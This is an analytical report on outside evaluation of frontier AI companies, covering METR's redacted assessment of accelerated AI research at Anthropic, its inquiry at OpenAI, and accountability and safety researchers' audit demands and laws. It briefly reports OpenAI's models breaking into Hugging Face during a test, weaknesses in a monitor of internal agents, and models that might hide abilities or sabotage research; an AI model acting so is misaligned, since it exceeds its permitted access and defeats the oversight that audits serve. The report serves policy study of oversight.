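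A veto is much worse for readers than a redaction because they may never find out about it. Suppose that a share b of all reviews would be unfavourable and that companies block a share v of those. The share of published reviews that are unfavourable is then

b(1 − v) / (1 − bv)

In a hypothetical case where half of all reviews are unfavourable and companies block 80% of those unfavourable reviews, only about 17% of published reviews would be unfavourable, and the companies would look far safer than they are. This is why an evaluator needs the right to announce that a company has blocked its work.

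### September's promises

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

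The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff. They can therefore check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which testing a finished model would not reveal. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

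There was also no settled way to pay the evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so, but until such funding exists, Accenture has a financial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

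### October's negotiations

On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. Negotiators had discussed having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, said such talks are difficult because the facts a company considers valuable intellectual property are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

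Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their public promises. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. Reuters had also seen a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. If that is accurate, at least some developers had accepted much freer terms than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking.

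Anthropic said that the report did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, findings and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new firms that were still learning how its models worked. This is hard to reconcile with the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which appeared a week later. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year by then, but Anthropic still had the right to veto that review. The old contract had probably not been updated to match the new policy, since METR expected different terms in future.

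METR set out its own terms in a 14 October statement on how it approaches risk assessments. They allow a company to redact non-public information, but METR may say whether the company has done so and whether any of METR's findings depend significantly on what is missing. METR had already said in its Frontier Risk Report in May that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

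A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and was in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess.

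*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that the six METR evaluators at Anthropic could publish their conclusions without a veto, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Both accounts are right, because METR reaches its own conclusions but Anthropic decides which of its private facts METR may publish to support them.

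### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first big test of such terms was METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

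Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had outside-the-box access but almost no access to the models themselves. That made sense for this question, because a company's records reveal more about how fast it is progressing than a conversation with its latest model does.

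Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is that AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

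METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up and the pace has doubled, those other causes alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.2 · (2 − 1) = 1.2

times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

In its redaction statement, METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check that evidence. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR listed the important ones in a table and added notes where they affected the argument.

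| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures; estimates of progress in algorithms |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | METR's guess of 80%; remarks by staff; informal polls | Most of METR's reasons for the guess |
| Could something slow it down? | METR's statement that it found no obvious bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks; forecasts for a future model |

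The cuts matter least in the first row. The public AECI analyses already give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, close to the 1.3 to 3 that METR considered plausible after seeing everything, so the hidden evidence did not greatly narrow METR's uncertainty about the overall pace. The hidden evidence matters much more for identifying the cause. An acceleration driven by AI could be self-reinforcing, while one that came mainly from hiring probably could not. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Readers cannot check why METR favored AI as the explanation and have to trust its judgment.

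Anthropic said it redacted the details because they were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also argued that they were commercially sensitive, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping competitors is plausible for the bottlenecks, since a rival that knew what was holding Anthropic back could avoid the same problem. In 2025, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

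What a company considers too sensitive to publish can also change quickly. A month after the assessment, Anthropic released its own pretraining loss curve and an upper limit on the computing used for most of its 2026 models. Outsiders do not know whether any of this was among the evidence it had removed from METR's report. If it was, the secret lost most of its value within weeks, and a rule that redactions expire after a few months would do the company little harm.

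Besides redaction, Anthropic influenced the report by limiting its scope. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew from that part of the plan halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody outside the company has verified the division.

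### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa quotes the wording as "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

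METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these figures, and the public version left out the admission that the true value might be above two.

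The omission matters because Anthropic's own safety policy attaches consequences to that number. The policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when its overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

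METR itself was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had only the public August report would have had little reason to suspect this.

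### Six days at OpenAI

That summer, METR conducted an outside inquiry at OpenAI on almost the opposite terms, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It published its report on 26 August. Three researchers had six days to answer seven agreed questions, and they sent no queries to the main model involved. That is 18 person-days of work, compared with nearly 140 for the assessment at Anthropic.

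Agreeing on questions in advance speeds up an inquiry and helps the company prepare the right records, but it limits the inquiry to problems that somebody has already thought of. If investigators cannot query the model, they cannot repeat the behaviour or change the circumstances to see whether it stops. They can therefore establish what happened more easily than why it happened or how likely it is to happen again.

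The published report was much more open, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that METR described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code. She believes a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can, even though she works at METR. Readers of the Anthropic assessment are in a much weaker position, because METR could pass on a smaller share of what it found important, despite having far more time and information.

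After a short inquiry, there is also no evaluator left inside the company to check whether it fixes the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Their review covered the system as it was up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses, and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use. METR has not verified the fixes.

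### Is an evaluator inside the company a real check?

In September, SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The terms of METR's work give several reasons to doubt that it is. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, may decline their requests, and decides which private evidence the public sees. METR also needs the company's goodwill to continue its work. It acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

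Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. That was the right response, but such conflicts will recur because the companies that evaluators assess are also the obvious employers for people with their skills. Accounting firms face a similar problem, but they are large enough to move an employee to another client. METR would have trouble replacing one of the few people who can do this work.

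Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can misjudge the evidence. Cotra argued in September that there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify strictly. She thinks outside investigators should behave like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions.

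Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from publications, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately with a competitor. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, need the details to take part in setting standards. And readers who can see the evidence can tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one. The last reason applies most directly to the November assessment, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic could have noticed if METR had misread the hidden evidence. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property.

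Cotra's own position illustrates the difficulty. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, so she had to reason from the published parts, as any outsider would. She asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from extra computing, which grows at a rate c, and from better methods, which grow at a rate s. If c stays the same while the total doubles, the new rate for methods has to be

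2(c + s) − c = c + 2s

which is 2 + c/s times the old one. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because of the other uncertainties. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, then

speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in work)

so the work has to go 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

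In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is surprisingly close. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji reactions. The formula also assumes much of what one would want to find out. The hidden estimates of algorithmic progress bear directly on s, and might have replaced several of these assumptions with data.

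The best reply to these objections is that the public would otherwise have learned much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have been published without them. METR described its access as unprecedented. It included measurements from several stages of training, forecasts for a future model, and the test scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument very hard to defend. Some of their scores were not redacted, so the public got evidence as well as METR's opinion.

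Access can also change evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes their finding somewhat more credible than if they had believed it from the start. Such a finding is more credible still when it is awkward for the company that gave the evaluators access, but this one was only partly awkward for Anthropic. Amodei had been warning for weeks that AI was speeding up AI research, and a company about to sell shares may welcome a finding that it is progressing twice as fast as before.

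Disclosing redactions is better than hiding them because it tells readers which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see, but it does not help them decide whether those conclusions are right. A second evaluator could help by studying the same private evidence and reaching its own verdict before seeing METR's. If the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust both, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything more. The second evaluator would need to be independent of both METR and Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to let it report any disagreement.

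All of this still depends on the company's consent. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. Legislators could then see the evidence without making it public, and Anthropic could not refuse them as it can refuse an evaluator. They would need expert help to interpret it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it.

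## What the accountability and safety communities both demand, and where they differ

Researchers who audit hiring tools, credit scores and social networks depended on companies' consent long before METR did. They were already asking for a legal right of access when many AI safety researchers still worried mainly about too much openness. Safety researchers now want many of the same things. Growing secrecy at frontier developers partly explains this, because it gave both groups the same problem. But some safety researchers called for outside audits before the worst of the secrecy began, and both groups took ideas from financial auditing.

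### What accountability researchers asked for

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 kinds of audit from outside AI, including inspections of nursing homes, clinical trials and company accounts. In every one, the auditors could see information that the public could not. Outsiders who examined AI systems usually had no right to such information, which the paper called the "most significant vulnerability" of AI audits. Outsiders who collected data without permission risked legal trouble. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist demand over their study of Facebook's advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

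The paper proposes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, a public body to supervise auditors, and limits on legal liability for auditors who follow professional standards. A registry would hold the results of every audit, at least in summary. Raji and colleagues also want companies to stop choosing and paying their own auditors. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. This is unusually strong evidence for pooled funding, though pollution is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

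For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an AI audit. Almost all (95%) wanted the law to require audits, but they disagreed about whether to require them for every system or only high-stakes ones. Most (82%) also wanted mandatory disclosure of results. About half of those wanted companies to release the full code, methods and findings, and the rest wanted only the key figures.

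Half of the independent auditors and 58% of the contractors lacked access they needed to data or technical details, while none of the in-house auditors did. Auditors complained even more often that companies did not act on their findings. In 65% of cases, the company had not committed to fixing what they found, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. These percentages are rough, since only 43 auditors answered the questions about unmet needs, and most respondents were American.

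In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and campaigners, to see what audits achieve. The effects of the academic studies were often unclear. Journalists had the most impact, although they usually work without a company's cooperation. One of their investigations led to the end of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favored rich, urban patients. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's choice of target and goals matters more to its success than the technical details of the evaluation.

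This counts against the view that deeper access is the main thing audits lack. But the journalists were investigating harms that leave evidence outside the company, such as court records, advertisements and patients who did not get a liver transplant. A model that sabotages research on its developer's own servers might leave no evidence that a journalist could find.

### The demands side by side

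Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed demands in the safety community. They want deep access for auditors, legal protection for good-faith research, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms, and an "auditor of auditors". The table combines their proposal with the safe-harbor proposal and the 2024 letter on the right to warn.

| Demand | Accountability researchers | Safety researchers |
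|---|---|---|
| Auditor access | A right to data and systems, if necessary through a controlled interface | Secure access to model internals, company records and staff, including for models used only in-house |
| Training data | Public information about sources, consent, personal data and bias | Enough detail to find contamination, poisoning and dangerous material |
| Legal protection for researchers | Protection for journalists and campaigners as well as academics | Protection for good-faith testing that follows agreed rules |
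| Incident reports | A system open to the people harmed | Reports from developers about dangerous behaviour and security failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Freedom to speak about discrimination and suppressed research | Freedom to warn about catastrophic risks, even if no law has been broken |
| Publication of findings | A registry of results, with full methods if possible | A redacted report for the public and a full one for the board and some regulators |

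The two lists agree most closely on legal protection, because the same terms of service put researchers at risk whether they test for racism or for help with weapons. They agree less on incident reports. Accountability researchers want to hear from the people harmed, though Raji and colleagues warn that reporting systems miss some of these people. Residents of poor neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report problems with their streets. The incidents that worry safety researchers may have no outside witness, so a complaints website would do little to reveal them and developers would have to report them. Requiring developers to report would do little, however, to gather accounts from the people harmed.

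Whistleblower protection was a minor theme in the accountability papers. It is not among the six recommendations in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and fewer than 40% of the auditors surveyed checked how a company protects whistleblowers. Technology workers pushed for it more. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused Pinterest of discrimination, co-sponsored a 2021 California law that stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to hide workplace harassment and discrimination. The employees who published the right-to-warn letter three years later wanted a similar freedom to talk about the risks of AI.

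Some accountability demands have no real counterpart on the safety side. The second priority of the people surveyed in 2022, after mandatory audits, was a duty to tell individuals when an algorithm is making decisions about them. They also wanted the people most at risk of harm to take part in audits. Both ideas make sense for someone refused a flat by a screening program, but it is less clear whom to notify about a risk that everyone shares.

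### Shared influence or independent agreement?

Safety researchers were interested in audits before the secrecy of 2023. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report with Brundage as lead author, recommended third-party audits and incident sharing so that developers could prove their claims about safety. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3 and still published long accounts of how it built its models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites 2020 work by Brundage and colleagues, so accountability researchers were also reading safety research.

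The two communities argued publicly in March 2023, although both wanted new rules for AI developers. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems and a robust system of auditing and certification. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They also called for rules that would make developers disclose their training data and model architectures.

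Direct contact between the two communities is easier to document from 2024. Casper and colleagues presented their argument for deeper access at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and their team included researchers from the safety organisations Apollo Research and GovAI. They cite Raji and colleagues for five general weaknesses in audits' scope, independence, access, professional standards and disclosure. They evidently knew the accountability literature and wanted to reach its readers. But their technical case, about gradients, activations and fine-tuning, comes from machine learning research, so the accountability literature's influence is clearer in how they framed the problem than in their evidence.

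Some people work in both communities. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, co-wrote *Outsider Oversight* and later worked with Goyal and colleagues on experiments that put a fairness audit and lie detection in the same framework. Raji signed the safe-harbor letter.

Raji et al. and Brundage et al. both propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The later paper may have taken the idea from the earlier one, but it is just as likely that both took it directly from accounting, the obvious place to look for rules on how outsiders check a company's private records.

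In July 2026, members of both communities signed the same legal brief supporting California's law on training data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed it with 28 scholars and groups. They included the Secure AI Project, which works on severe risks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control. The privacy group EPIC, a civil rights organisation that opposes mass surveillance, and Margot Kaminski, a specialist in algorithmic accountability, signed too. So did an association of voice actors. The brief shows that the signatories wanted the same result in court, but their reasons may differ.

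However, another of the law's supporters, an accountability group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), seems to have taken up a safety argument. According to its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP endorsed the law in 2024 because of unfair decisions about jobs, housing and loans. By 2026 it was also arguing that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that nobody can check this without disclosure.

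The two sides also share some objections to the new evaluators inside companies. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, and the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo fears that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise the friends they make there, and Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Both also distrust the companies' right to redact.

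Secrecy explains part of the agreement between the two communities. Nobody needed to demand full reasoning traces before OpenAI hid them, and safety researchers had less reason to ask for training details when developers published them. The agreement also grew because models became more dangerous, companies used them internally for months, and lawmakers began to write rules that relied on audits. Many safety researchers oppose publishing model weights, even though it would reduce secrecy, so secrecy is not the only concern.

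### How far the law meets the shared demands

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for any new general-purpose model they release in the EU. The deadline for older models is August 2027. Under the official template, developers must list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They don't have to list individual works, and they can describe data licensed from private owners in general terms. They can also give the amount of text as a range, and one of the ranges runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the summary is of little use for estimating how much computing power was used to train a model.

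Developers of the most capable models must also test them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories to the code of practice agree to use outside evaluators unless a new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The detailed reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary without the sensitive parts. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test released models under the code's rules and publish their findings. This comes close to a safe harbor, but the code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it.

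Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, request access to source code, and examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets. These powers are strong, but they belong to the Commission, and a journalist who suspects a fault in a model still has no general right to inspect it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are also vital and that the EU AI Act leaves a gap there.

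California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require any involvement. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, developers may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must then describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR now does something similar in its reviews.

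Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The reports are confidential, and from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary once a year. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. This is a serious gap, because a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is a near miss, and aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that they can learn from them before anyone dies.

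California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post a summary of the training data for generative AI systems offered to Californians. The summary must give the data's sources or owners, its volume, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Developers can keep the datasets, source code and weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

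Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over the state's AI training data law. It argued that datasets are trade secrets whose value depends on their not being public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). It also claimed that the law is vague and forces companies to speak. On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found the trade secret claim too abstract. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. xAI appealed on 17 March and asked the appeals court on 18 November to reverse the ruling. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no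 published decision as of 28 November.

The companies' argument is reasonable in principle, since a rival could learn something from the name of an obscure but valuable dataset. But xAI had to identify such a secret. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds in its brief that xAI had already posted a summary without suffering the economic devastation xAI predicted.

The law also appears to require little detail about training data. Popular AI explains that an illustrator may learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but not whether it contains a particular drawing. The same lack of detail is a problem for CAIDP's concern about weapons, because a general statement that a company cleaned its data would not reveal whether it removed the dangerous biology.

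From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. As in California, developers may redact what they publish.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. New York City's rule on hiring tools shows how such requirements can fail. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the rule applied to them, so a missing report did not prove a violation. Illinois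 has far fewer companies to watch, which should make evasion harder, but the quality of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see and who pays them.

So far, Congress has only introduced bills, including the FRONTIER Act. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal bills would require audits of frontier companies. No state law currently gives researchers the right to inspect a frontier model without the developer's invitation.

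### Present harms and loss of control

California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a particular dialect, and hundreds of them come to harm over a year. This would probably not qualify, because the harm would be spread across hundreds of separate conversations. Someone who studies discrimination would consider it a central case for an audit.

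What auditors need also depends on the kind of harm. Unequal error rates show up in statistics, so more answers and better information about the people affected help most. A model that hides its abilities may behave perfectly in every answer an auditor collects, so collecting more answers may not help. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues are consistent with this, since extra access did little for their fairness audit and much more for detecting manipulation and lies. The two communities can therefore disagree about how much access an audit needs and both be right about their own audits.

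The division is less strict than it was. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at addiction to AI and self-harm as well as misuse and security. But their summary does not include discrimination among its examples, so an auditor who followed it could examine a company without comparing how its model treats different groups.

### Public evidence or confidential access

Accountability researchers tend to want audit results published so that journalists, campaigners and victims' lawyers can use them. Brundage and colleagues would rather have auditors see confidential details and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

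The communities do not divide neatly on this question. Raji and colleagues accept that access need not be direct or complete. They cite a government test of face recognition in which companies run their own models behind an interface, so the testers never receive the models. They also see advantages in limited disclosure. For instance, the accounting oversight board does not publish certain defects that an audit firm fixes within a year.

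Some safety researchers want far more openness than this. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to let anyone see almost everything AI researchers see and run any experiment they can run. Weights and customer data would stay protected, even from the researchers. Cotra's work at METR shows why this appeals to her. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had to link each question to a specific risk in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers.

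Cotra admits that companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The plan assumes that the two countries have agreed to regulate AI together. Without such an agreement, publishing every method would speed up the race that safety researchers fear, so for now the plan is a weak argument against confidential audits.

### Open weights: remedy or danger

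In October 2023, Mozilla published a statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Birhane and Raji both held positions at the Mozilla Foundation when they wrote their 2024 review of audits. As an example of what openness allows, the review cites Ryan Steed and Aylin Caliskan's study of bias in an openly available image generator. Others later found similar problems in closed commercial products.

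GovAI's Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued the same autumn that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way. They accepted that openness helps outside researchers and proposed getting the same benefits by other means, such as giving auditors access. Their argument rests on the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggested in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that it is better to ask how much an open model adds to what a criminal could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that existing research could not answer this for most kinds of misuse. The answer also changes as models improve. An open model that adds almost nothing to a web search is worth having for the research it allows, but that research may not justify releasing one that can build working attacks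 on a browser.

Much of the dispute could be settled model by model. A biased image generator harms people whether or not its weights are public, and publishing them lets outsiders find out why it is biased. For a model that could help cause mass deaths, giving vetted auditors access offers many of the benefits of publication with much less danger.

### Whose risks get attention

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors thought that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from people AI was already harming and flattered the companies by making their products seem all-powerful. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They were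 still more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence that, for readers, one worry does not simply push out the other. But we can learn little from it about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have limited money. The recent state laws on frontier developers deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so campaigners against discrimination may reasonably ask what they have gained from the alliance. AB 2013 is an exception, because information about training data is useful to both causes.

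### When transparency changes nothing

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford attacked an assumption common in both communities, that whoever can see inside a system can understand it and then hold somebody responsible. They argue that each step can fail. A company may bury the important facts in detail, or the system may change after the inspection. People may also understand what is wrong but have no power to stop it, in which case exposure can leave them more cynical. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines, including who profits and who can change it, as well as the inside of the algorithm.

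Later evidence mostly supports Ananny and Crawford's view that transparency alone is not enough. Companies have ignored recommendations from auditors who could see the problem. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable when it is not. Raji and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered only one of its assessments, controlled how the results reached the public, and made readers sign a confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues agree that transparency alone is not enough, but their main remedy is better experts, whereas Ananny and Crawford worry about who has power.

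Disclosure can work when someone is able to act on it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit showing that face analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

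The comparison cannot prove that publicity caused the improvement, because companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups and there were no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. The auditors had only black-box access, but they named the companies, published a number that anyone could understand, and embarrassed firms that wanted customers to trust their products. Frontier developers also care about their reputations, but an outsider cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model to see whether the company has fixed it. For such models, publicity needs to be backed by an auditor who can repeat the test and a regulator who can penalize the company.
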